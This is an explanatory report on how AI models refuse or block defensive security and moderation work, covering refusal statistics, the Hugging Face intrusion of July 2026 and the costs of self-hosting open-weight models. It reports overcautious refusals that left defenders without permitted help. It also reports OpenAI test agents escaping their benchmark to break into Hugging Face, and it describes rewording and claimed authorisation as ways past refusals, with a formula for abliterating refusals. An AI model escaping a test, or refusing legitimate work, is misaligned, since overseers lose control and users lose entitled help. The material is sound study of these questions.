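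Models that answered some requests for proofs of concept were poor at distinguishing lower-risk requests from higher-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra did refuse more of the higher-risk requests (13%) than of the lower-risk ones (4%), as it should, but Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk requests and only 76% of the higher-risk ones.

The three open-weight models hardly refused anything. GLM 5.3 refused none of its 1,290 requests, DeepSeek's model refused five, and Xiaomi's MiMo refused ten. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from the hosting company's filter, which a team running the model itself would not have encountered. On the requests whose results the researchers could check, the three models completed 62–68% of the safe ones and 59–64% of the risky ones. These are the best figures in the study for defenders, but they also suggest that open-weight models would do little to turn attackers away.

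Provider filters or an automatic switch to another model accounted for 99.5% of refusals among the closed models. This is encouraging for vetted access, since a provider can relax a filter for one customer without retraining the model. But nearly all of Astra's blocks were immediate, and a filter that acts before the model responds hides whether the model would also have refused. If the provider removed the filter for a customer, the model might still refuse some requests because of its training.

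Late blocks waste money as well as time. Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens (short pieces of text, by which providers usually bill) on average before the filter stopped it. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or Terra had already saved a working proof of concept or exploit in its folder, so the block did not keep the dangerous result from the user.

The researchers ran each request only once and give no error bars, and pairs of experts agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe only 82% of the time. A more important limitation is that "risky" describes the finished product, regardless of who asked for it. For a penetration tester with a signed contract, every refused exploit is a false refusal, so his false refusal rate for exploits would be 100% on five of the seven closed models.

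### Whether it helps to explain oneself

At the student competition, mentioning authorisation or a defensive role seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that did so and 11.6% of those that did not. The rate was 50% when a prompt also contained an attack word, but judging by the published percentages, only about ten prompts combined the two, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

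Campbell and colleagues then had the prompts reworded to remove the authorisation while keeping the technical request, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same. But the researchers describe rewording the prompts that the models had refused, and models don't always answer the same prompt in the same way. Some of those prompts might have been answered on a second attempt unchanged, and the researchers report no control for this.

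Their example is also not purely defensive. A student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. Llama refused, but it explained how to build the tool in response to a reworded prompt about a "challenge" and improving skills. The request may have been legitimate, but an attacker could have used the same instructions.

Newer models don't respond consistently when users say who they are. Saebo and colleagues added four kinds of introduction to the requests for 50 of their tasks, presenting the user as a student with a lab assignment, a member of the software's security team, a penetration tester with written authorisation, or a researcher running a benchmark. Three of the five models hardly changed. Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests with every introduction, down from 53.4% to between 37.0% (the student) and 50.7%. Terra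 refused fewer risky requests, down from 54.5% to as little as 20.8%. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) presented 400 runs as authorised penetration tests, and no refusal persisted after the authorisation was repeated once.

Explaining a request can lead one model to refuse an honest user and another to help a liar. A defender can't know in advance whether an explanation will lead to a refusal or to help, and neither result depends on whether the explanation is true.

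### Deciding by content or by target

If purpose is so unreliable, developers could base refusals on something else. Linder and colleagues, in their framework for judging technical content, propose rating each request on five properties:

- offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- offensive risk: how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be
- technical complexity: how much expertise the answer would supply
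- defensive benefit: how much the answer could improve someone's security
- expected frequency for legitimate users: how often honest people ask for such a thing

The last two estimate the harm from a false refusal, which a list of forbidden topics leaves out. Frequency matters because refusing a common request hurts more honest users than refusing a rare one, and because rarity is weak evidence of bad intent.

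In one example, two users ask how to make their own software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco Meraki network device. The usual catalogues of attack techniques put both requests in the same category, since intruders use automatic startup to keep their software running after a restart. The experts working with Linder and colleagues rated the Windows request as less risky, less demanding and more common among honest users, so a developer could allow it and refuse the other. But they rated the defensive benefit of both as negligible, so a model following the strictest sample policy, which requires low risk and at least moderate benefit, would refuse both.

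Nobody has yet shown that a policy written with this framework refuses fewer defenders. The experts assigned the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective and would prefer to base those on providers' data about what users actually ask. The framework also applies to each prompt separately, so an attacker can still split the work into harmless-looking pieces.

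In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) suggest that an agent should examine the target before deciding whether to refuse. Their test results support this. On harmless dummy servers that carried the web addresses of real sites, the six models competent enough to do the work refused between 13% and 100% of the tests. On realistic production sites with planted flaws, six of the eight models tested refused 5% or less. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the tests on the dummy servers and none on the realistic sites.

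Newer models have since replaced these, but the result matters for the trade-off described earlier. A model that makes both errors so often can reduce one without increasing the other, so a developer could help defenders and hinder attackers at once by teaching it to tell the targets apart.

Inspecting a target doesn't show whether the user has permission to test it, and Jones and colleagues accept that agents cannot reliably verify this. They would have agents always refuse to test government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems. That rule protects hospitals from strangers, but agents following it would also refuse to help a hospital's own security team test its systems.

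### A block as a clue

A refusal may occasionally be useful to the person who gets it. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery" in *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*. The company says that safeguards meant to keep models from helping attackers can also point to issues that defenders can interpret and act on. If a model reviews most of a program normally but a filter stops it at one file, that file may deserve a closer look.

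How strongly a block suggests that code is dangerous depends on how much more often the filter blocks dangerous code than sound code. Astra's filter blocked every request for a proof of concept, so a defender learns nothing about the code when it blocks another. A block during an ordinary code review could be more informative, because the filter allowed nearly all of those reviews. However, Saebo and colleagues tested only code with known flaws, so they did not measure how often a filter would block sound code.

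## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, hosted models blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in at the company. The case illustrates what a refusal can mean to someone handling an emergency, which tests of how often models refuse seldom show. People on both sides of the dispute over open weights now cite it. Nearly all the facts come from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and both have an interest in how people interpret them.

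### What the responders had to read

Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, AI agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, collected credentials (the keys and tokens that let people and software log in) and used them to reach other internal systems. The last recorded action was on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut the agents' network access.

The company later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, including two days of preparation, some of it on other companies' systems. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the first action to the early hours of 9 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the IT company noze, gives a daily breakdown, including 7,677 actions on 11 July.

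Most of the actions failed, but the responders still had to find the ones that had worked, because a single overlooked stolen key might let the intruder back in. Reading the whole log at one action a minute would take one person about 290 hours. Hugging Face therefore wanted AI agents to go through it, rebuild the sequence of events, list every credential touched and separate real damage from decoys.

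### The blocked logs

The team first tried hosted models. The work required submitting real attack commands and exploit code in bulk. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July.

Hugging Face did not name the models until 27 July, when it published a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). They were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The first disclosure referred to "providers" in the plural, so another company's model may have blocked the logs too, but neither Forlini nor noze names one. "A large part" also implies that the Claude models did some of the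 work, which people tend to leave out when they retell the story as a complete lockout.

In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, by contrast, Fable 5 seldom refused to search logs. The results probably differ because of what the logs contained. Hugging Face needed a model to decode the intruder's encrypted code, which is closer to malware analysis than to searching a log. noze reports that the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same way as launching one.

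Anthropic also had a recent reason for caution. In June, the Trump administration had used export controls to stop distribution of Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak in its cyber safeguards, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). This may help explain why the filters were so strict, but their block was still a false refusal.

Hugging Face doesn't say in its disclosure how much time the team lost to the blocks. It says that AI did in hours what would usually take days, but that compares AI with work by hand. Hugging Face published the disclosure on a Thursday and detected the intrusion the same week, so the failed attempt and the successful analysis together took a few days at most. It also doesn't say whether the blocks happened while the agents were still inside, when a delay would have been much more serious than after the team had shut them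 out.

### What GLM-5.2 did

The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used a quantised version, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. NVIDIA (2026) had released this version on 25 June, less than three weeks before the intrusion ended, under a licence that allows commercial use.

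Decoding was probably the most valuable part of the work. The agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of the data they sent, so the evidence in the logs was unreadable until it was decoded. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered once it had worked out the encryption. If the responders had stopped there, they might have left many stolen credentials valid, although the company had also begun replacing secrets more widely as a precaution.

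*China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that GLM-5.2 had helped contain the attack. Yacine Jernite, who heads machine learning at Hugging Face, told CNBC much the same. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read the later investigations closely and saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, which quotes both men, concludes that the team used the model mostly to investigate the attack afterwards.

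Hugging Face's own account favours Patel. The team was already trying to stop the intrusion when it retrieved the agents' logs from an outside machine, so that effort began before GLM-5.2 had those logs to read. But containing an intrusion includes finding out which credentials to cancel as well as cutting a connection, and Jernite may have meant containment in this broader sense. GLM-5.2 clearly sped up the investigation and probably the clean-up, but whether it helped to stop the agents is much less clear.

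Self-hosting had a second benefit, privacy. Hugging Face says that no attacker data, and none of the credentials mentioned in it, left the company's environment. This can be true only of the analysis with GLM-5.2, because the team had already sent attack material to hosted models, and a request reaches the provider even if it is blocked. Hugging Face switched to a local model because of the blocks, and welcomed the privacy afterwards. Other organisations may have to use a local model from the start, because law or contract forbids them to share such data.

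Hugging Face advises defenders, based on this experience, to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. noze adds that the response plan should name a fallback model for when the usual one refuses, and that the team should test it beforehand. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

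This is good advice even for a team that prefers hosted models, since a test with realistic malware would show what those models block before an incident happens. But Hugging Face was unusually well placed to improvise because its business involves working with open-weight models. Many security teams would first have to find hardware to run them.

### The attacker was another company's test

Hugging Face did not know what had attacked it when it published its disclosure. It suggested a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but both suggestions were wrong.

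OpenAI worked this out within days. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to odd activity in their own research systems, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the intrusion.

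On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. The models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers it uses in its products. OpenAI explained in its August technical report that the unreleased model, an internal research prototype, did most of the damage.

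The case therefore can't support the premise that attackers avoid safeguards by using open models. No human ordered the attack or picked a tool for it, and nobody jailbroke anything. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails". He may be right about criminals in general, but he believed that this attack also had humans behind it, and that his team had caught it before they became involved.

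The attacking models ran with reduced safeguards because their developer wanted to test them, while the responders faced the full safeguards of a commercial product. If Hugging Face's agents had needed reduced safeguards too, Hugging Face would have had to arrange this with a provider in advance or run its own model.

OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe, but it is judging its own product after an embarrassing failure. If it is right, those safeguards might have stopped the attack had they been in place. In the same incident, another safeguard wrongly blocked a defender.

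### Two readings of the case

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that America gains nothing by limiting its models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng called the case a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier, and used it to argue against lobbying to restrict them. He accepts refusals for some requests, such as detailed directions for self-harm or clearly criminal acts.

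Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published nearly the opposite reading. Its analyst thinks the most capable models have likely been good for security overall so far, probably because developers restrict who can use them. If abilities like those of OpenAI's agents became widely available, the analyst would expect many more attacks at least as sophisticated as this one.

The two readings can be reconciled, because reconstructing an attack is a different task from carrying one out. Fortune, citing Business Insider, described GLM-5.2 as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it was good enough to work out what GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype had done. For this task, the defenders needed a model that would process the logs, but it did not have to be as capable as the attacker's, and no one had to release a stronger one. The same may not be true of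 finding flaws before an intruder does, and the investigation provides little evidence about that.

Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. Delangue was harsher in Forlini's report, complaining of tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get a customer's account flagged during an incident. He praised open models because they let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business depends on open models, which is a reason to prefer the disclosure where the two differ in tone.

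### Could Hugging Face have had vetted access?

Hugging Face was not in OpenAI's trusted-access programme when the agents attacked. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had since admitted the company, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. But the models known to have blocked the logs were Anthropic's, so membership would have helped only by giving the team a different model to try.

Anthropic already had its own programme, the Cyber Verification Program, which it launched in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, as Helton described at the time. Hugging Face could have applied about three months before the intrusion. It doesn't mention an application in its disclosure, and the blocks suggest that it had either no exemption or one that didn't cover this work. Applying during the emergency would probably not have helped, because Helton waited a few days for approval.

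It is less clear whether approval in advance would have been enough. In the autumn, Anthropic's programme had a level of access that expressly covered incident response and malware analysis, but in July an approved team might still have had some requests blocked. The team would also have had to send Anthropic the logs, including any credentials it had not removed.

The case compares a self-hosted model with ordinary hosted access. It is weak evidence that vetted access can't meet defenders' needs, because Hugging Face seems not to have tried it. Defenders also have to arrange either self-hosting or vetted access before a break-in.

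Anthropic responded publicly to the incident by reviewing its own cybersecurity tests for similar escapes, and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The review is important for the safety of testing, but it doesn't address the complaint about blocked responders.

### Andrew Ng's security scan

In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) soon reported a refusal of his own. By his account, his team wanted a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent he had helped release. The team tried Claude Code (with Fable 5) and OpenAI's programming tool Codex (with GPT-5.6 Sol). Codex mapped out possible lines of attack and then refused to go further. Claude Code was apparently going to continue with a less capable model. The team completed the review with the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

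This looks like a mistake, because Anthropic says that anyone may use its generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. The case also shows that false refusals can affect ordinary software developers, who may not think of themselves as security professionals and so may never apply for vetted access.

Ng's case is weaker than Hugging Face's. Nobody was attacking OpenWorker, and its code was already public, so the team risked little by sending it to a provider. Ng was also offered a less capable Claude model, and he doesn't report what it would have missed or list what the open models found. He says the open models helped his team "gain confidence" in its system, but a poor review can also increase confidence.

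Ng writes that he cannot think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But anyone can download OpenWorker and ask for the same scan, so the provider cannot tell from the request alone whether it came from a programmer or a thief.

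## Which models defensive security tools run on

Most defensive tools whose makers disclose which models they use run on closed, hosted ones. Many of these tools predate the strict filters that providers now put around their best models, so the pattern may be changing.

### An inventory

The best-documented tools come from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached the final with programs that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The winner, Team Atlanta, sent most of its requests to three OpenAI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* names only OpenAI and Anthropic models for the teams in second and third place. The models that two other finalists used most also came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. One of the two, Fuzzing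 Brain, also used Google's Gemini, according to slides from O2 Lab.

Commercial security work also uses closed models. OpenAI is giving Microsoft its most capable models for security work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models*. AISLE, a company that finds and repairs flaws in open-source software, uses a mix of models and can swap one for another.

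The research tool in *Ulysses* (2026) comes closest to depending on open weights. It finds flaws in web applications and writes exploits to prove them. Its planning step runs on the open-weight GLM-5 because Claude and GPT models are likely to refuse it. The researchers needed a model that would not refuse, but they did not need to run it themselves, since they used GLM-5 through Amazon's hosted service.

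| Tool or user | Models | Role of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta, first in AIxCC) | Mainly o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3 | None among the main models |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits, second) | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | None among the main models |
| RoboDuck (Theori, third) | Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini | None among the main models |
| 42-b3yond-6ug's system (finalist) | GPT and Claude models | None among the main models |
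| Fuzzing Brain (finalist) | Claude, OpenAI and Gemini models | None among the main models |
| Microsoft's security teams | OpenAI's most capable models | None named |
| AISLE's bug-finder | A mix, including Claude | Possible but not required |
| PentAGI (open-source attack-testing framework) | The user's choice | Possible but not required |
| Ulysses | GLM-5 for planning | Needed in practice, because of refusals |
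| Hugging Face's log analysis, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Needed, because of refusals |

An open-source tool can run on a closed-weight model. AIxCC required finalists to publish their code, so anyone can download Buttercup, but Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* gives GPT-4.1 as the preferred model for Buttercup's patching component.

The contest's rules also favoured closed models. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), during the rounds teams could use the internet only to reach commercial models that the organisers had approved and resources for building their systems. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) says the final allowed custom models, so teams could have brought their own open-weight models. DARPA lists only each team's top three models, so a small custom model could be missing.

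The inventory probably undercounts open-weight models because it leaves out private deployments. A team that self-hosts to keep its data secret has little reason to announce which model it runs. CrowdFense's preference for local models is known only because its technical head talked to a reporter. Cisco publishes Foundation-Sec, an open-weight model tuned for security, but the release doesn't show who uses it.

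The age of the models also matters. The finalists chose their models in 2025, and their systems had to produce proofs of concept. Most of the newer closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested would not write any. If Trail of Bits moved Buttercup to one of those models, the proof-of-concept step would probably fail unless the provider loosened the filter.

The finalists didn't always need the strongest model, though. Trail of Bits reports that Buttercup found 28 flaws without reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Team Atlanta found that the small GPT-4o-mini often did better at patching than larger models. This suggests that a useful defensive tool could run on a good open-weight model, even one weaker than the best closed models.

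### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. AISI found that the open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

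The lower figure for GLM-5.2 comes from 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and attacking websites, on which it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, which a model must attack in many steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek's model was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time.

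AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks, none of which had defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly underestimate them.

An open-weight model that is only months behind the best closed models can still be much less capable. AISI measured some of its biggest jumps ever in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. When GLM-5.2 matched a February model in June, the best closed models were already well ahead of both.

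AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, shortly before its weights were released, and found it well behind the leading American models. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to write exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits*. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On a 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 steps, Kimi K3 17 and the leading models 28.5.

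However, the institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. A penetration tester with an ordinary account would not get the 76% performance, because the filters would block much of the work. Kimi K3, at 32%, may well be the most capable model that tester can use for this work, while an attacker would need to defeat the filters to do better.

All these tests measure how well models attack. They are a reasonable guide to how well a model can find flaws or test a network, but a poor guide to whether it can write a safe repair. Claims about defensive work are often anecdotes. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) relays a developer's claim that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250, which is weak evidence of how it would do on other code. David Sacks added that the American models had refused the work.

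Security teams can use *CWE-bench* (2026) to compare how well candidate models do defensive work. The benchmark covers 183 kinds of weakness, and its developers have published 100 tasks. Each task contains a code repository to audit, an automatic check of the result and a reference patch.

### Who did the searching in the Mythos comparison

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws. Within days, people were claiming that small open models could find the same flaws. The claim comes from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Fort, who founded AISLE, a competitor of Anthropic's at finding flaws. Fort tested eight models, six of them open-weight, on bugs from Anthropic's announcement.

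All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The faulty function copies up to 400 bytes from a network packet into a space with 96 bytes left, so up to 304 bytes can spill into neighbouring memory. Results varied more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One open-weight model explained the whole flaw, another explained most of it, and a third labelled the code safe.

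But Fort gave each model the faulty function, so the models didn't have to search for it. He also explained where the function's data came from, and some prompts included hints such as "consider wraparound behavior". He acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone. He argues that a well-built tool also narrows the search before it uses a model. That is true, but Fort knew where the flaw was, while a tool would also give the model many functions that have no flaw.

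After a reader's challenge, Fort gave the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the open-weight models wrongly reported a flaw in 11 of 16 attempts. At that rate, a tool that sent them 1,000 sound functions would raise about 690 false alarms. It might raise far fewer in practice, because repaired code closely resembles the faulty version and is harder to recognize as sound than most code. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, made no mistake in three attempts at the repaired function.

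Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether models could find two flaws when given the whole file containing each one. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, ran five models eight times on each flaw. Three models were closed, and Semgrep calls the other two open-source. The models named the right function as the main finding and explained part of what was wrong in only three of 80 attempts. When Semgrep supplied only the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded every time, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus succeeded six times out of eight.

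Semgrep's test shows how much of the work lies in choosing what to look at. It does not show that defenders need closed models, because closed and open models both failed at the search. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) provides no evidence about open-weight models, because its public models were GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

In a comment under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort replied that critics were confusing his experiments on small models with AISLE's real discoveries. AISLE says its tool has found over 180 confirmed flaws in more than 30 projects. These discoveries are much better evidence that defenders can do without Mythos than the experiments are. But Fort does not say which models found the flaws, so nobody can tell how many an open-weight model would have found.

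### What removing refusals changes

A common way to edit refusals out of an open-weight model is abliteration, which relies on the finding that refusal corresponds roughly to one direction in the model's internal activity. Someone runs the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, averages the activity for each group, and takes the difference between the averages as the refusal direction *r*, scaled to length 1. The edit then removes that direction from the activity *h*:

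*h′ = h − α (r · h) r*

Here *r · h* measures how much of the activity points towards refusal, and *α* sets how much of that part to remove, so *α* = 1 removes all of it. Applying the same change to the weights makes it permanent.

If refusals were the only thing limiting a model at security work, removing them should not make it worse at that work. David and Gervais (2026) tested this in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* by comparing four open-weight models with an uncensored version of each. Each version worked as an agent and attempted 30 small tasks five times each. The tasks included locating a flaw, showing that an attacker could reach it, and verifying a patch.

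| Model | Stock version | Uncensored version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 | 21 of 150 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 | 16 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 | 3 of 150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

The uncensored versions of Google's two Gemma models did better than the originals. The uncensored versions of Llama and Qwen did worse, although Qwen's drop was small enough to be chance. The uncensored Llama mostly failed because it could no longer use the tools properly. No version of any model passed the hardest tasks, triggering a flaw and verifying a patch.

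Even Gemma's gains probably did not come from removing refusals. The stock 31B model never refused in these runs, and the uncensored Gemma models also did better on ordinary programming tasks. Third parties made the uncensored versions and may have changed more than the refusals.

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared stock and abliterated models on single requests and found a more even split. Stock Gemma was often better at detecting vulnerable code and identifying the type of flaw, especially when the prompt used neutral wording. The abliterated version was better at repairs, with 32.8% of its patches for Java programs compiling, compared with 9.0% for the stock model. A patch that compiles may still leave the flaw open, so these percentages don't show how often either model fixed the flaw.

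Abliteration can also change a model's judgement on tasks unrelated to refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports results from a betting task that the stock models never refused. Altered Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than stock Gemma, and altered Qwen did so 7.4 points more often than stock Qwen. Both altered models used fewer words expressing uncertainty. If the same happened in security work, an analyst might get a more confident report on a suspicious file without better evidence.

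Many defenders can avoid these side effects by choosing a model that seldom refuses to begin with, such as GLM 5.3.

### The cost of running GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to its developer. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the weights would take up 372 GB. SemiAnalysis puts the number of parameters in the published files at about 753 billion, which would take up about 377 GB. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, so the calculation applies to it too.

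The actual files can be larger. NVIDIA's 4-bit version is about 465 GB, according to *GLM-5.2*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models. It is that large because NVIDIA compressed only some of the layers to 4 bits. The model uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, but all of its parameters have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

The machine also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text, so reading logs for an investigation takes a lot of it. vLLM's standard setup is a server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 753 GB, which leaves 375 GB for everything else. *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8* describes a 4-bit version that reduces the weights to 368 GB, so the same server can handle a million tokens at once instead of about 500,000. Its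 developers report no measurable loss of quality.

Hardware prices change quickly and vary by supplier, so these prices are assumptions. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, eight cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous use. If a server with all eight costs $400,000, buying it becomes cheaper than renting after almost two years of continuous use, excluding the cost of electricity and staff.

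A hosted model is cheaper unless a team uses it heavily. AISI paid about $85 for an attempt of up to 100 million tokens on a simulated network with Claude Opus, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 at its developer's prices. The $210,000 would buy about seven attempts a day with Opus or more than twelve with hosted GLM-5.2. Few security teams need that much, so most would be paying extra for privacy or freedom from refusals.

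A team that needs the model only in emergencies would pay much less. Renting the same processors for three days would cost about $1,700, if the team could get them at short notice.

### Four arrangements

Cisco Talos describes four ways for a security team to avoid depending on a provider's safeguards. Owning the hardware gives the most control, but buying processors can take months, and running them requires specialists most teams don't employ.

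Defenders who rent capacity from a company such as Together AI or Amazon don't need their own hardware. But dedicated machines are often scarce, and shared ones can reintroduce both data concerns and filters like the one Saebo and colleagues encountered with Xiaomi's model.

Automatic fallback sends only the refused prompts to a smaller, weaker model that the team controls. This approach costs less at the start, but the team has to make sure both models interpret a prompt the same way. The weaker model also gets the work that most resembles an attack, such as writing exploits, where the best closed models are furthest ahead. It may be good enough for unscrambling malware but not for testing a browser.

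The most speculative proposal is a model shared across a sector. Industries already have groups that exchange warnings about attacks, and Talos suggests that these could jointly pay for an unconstrained model and govern it themselves. If 40 hospitals split the assumed annual rent of $210,000, each would pay about $5,300. The group would have to start from open weights, and the Kimi K3 results make it doubtful that such a model could match closed ones at exploit work, although Talos imagines a shared model as capable as any of them.

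The members would also have to agree on what the model may do, and they would all need it at once if the whole sector were attacked. For very long texts, the vLLM project suggests starting with a limit of 32 simultaneous requests on a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 processors. At that limit, if 40 hospitals investigating the same attack sent requests at once, some would have to wait.

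## Content moderation and child protection

Content moderators have a milder version of the security teams' problem, because much of their work only requires a model to read harmful text. A label such as "threat" doesn't help an abuser, whereas an exploit written for a penetration tester would also be useful to a criminal. A developer can therefore let a model read harmful text without letting it write any, but safeguards don't always distinguish between the two.

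### Labelling, writing and investigating

Labelling means deciding whether a post breaks a rule. The prompt has to contain the post, slurs included, so a filter that screens prompts may block it even though the answer would be a single word. The model may also refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models trained on harmful requests paired with refusals learn to associate refusing with the wording of those requests, including wording that is harmless in itself. An abusive post pasted into a prompt contains plenty of such wording.

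Moderators also need abusive posts to train and test their filters, and real examples of the subtler kinds are scarce. Asking a model to write them is a dual-use request, because the output is itself abusive and anyone could post it. Safeguards don't always prevent this work. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus to write captions whose meaning changes when read with a picture. They obtained 7,506 candidates for a test set on hateful memes and similar posts. Such a set includes examples that are hateful only in combination with the picture and others that merely look hateful, such as a victim's account of abuse, because a filter has to learn from both. Explicit calls to violence would presumably be harder to get from a closed model.

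The third task is investigating a network of abusers. An investigator may have months of messages from a forum and want to know who recruits, who sells, and which accounts belong to the same person. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, read offenders' conversations on the dark web. One offender they quoted was surprised at "how uncensored" AI image tools were, according to Henrys (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025*. A model that helped with an archive of such conversations would have to read a lot of explicit talk about abusing children. This resembles Hugging Face's problem with its logs, since a passage that the model refuses to read may be the one that links two accounts.

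### Measured refusals

In one of the few measurements of refusals in labelling, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced as its flagship, refused 22.16% of hate-speech samples. It refused 6.54% under their own method, which imitates a trial. One copy of the model argues that a post is hateful, another defends it, and a third reads the arguments and decides. The model may refuse less because the prompts make the purpose clearer, though the honest explanations described earlier had mixed effects in security work.

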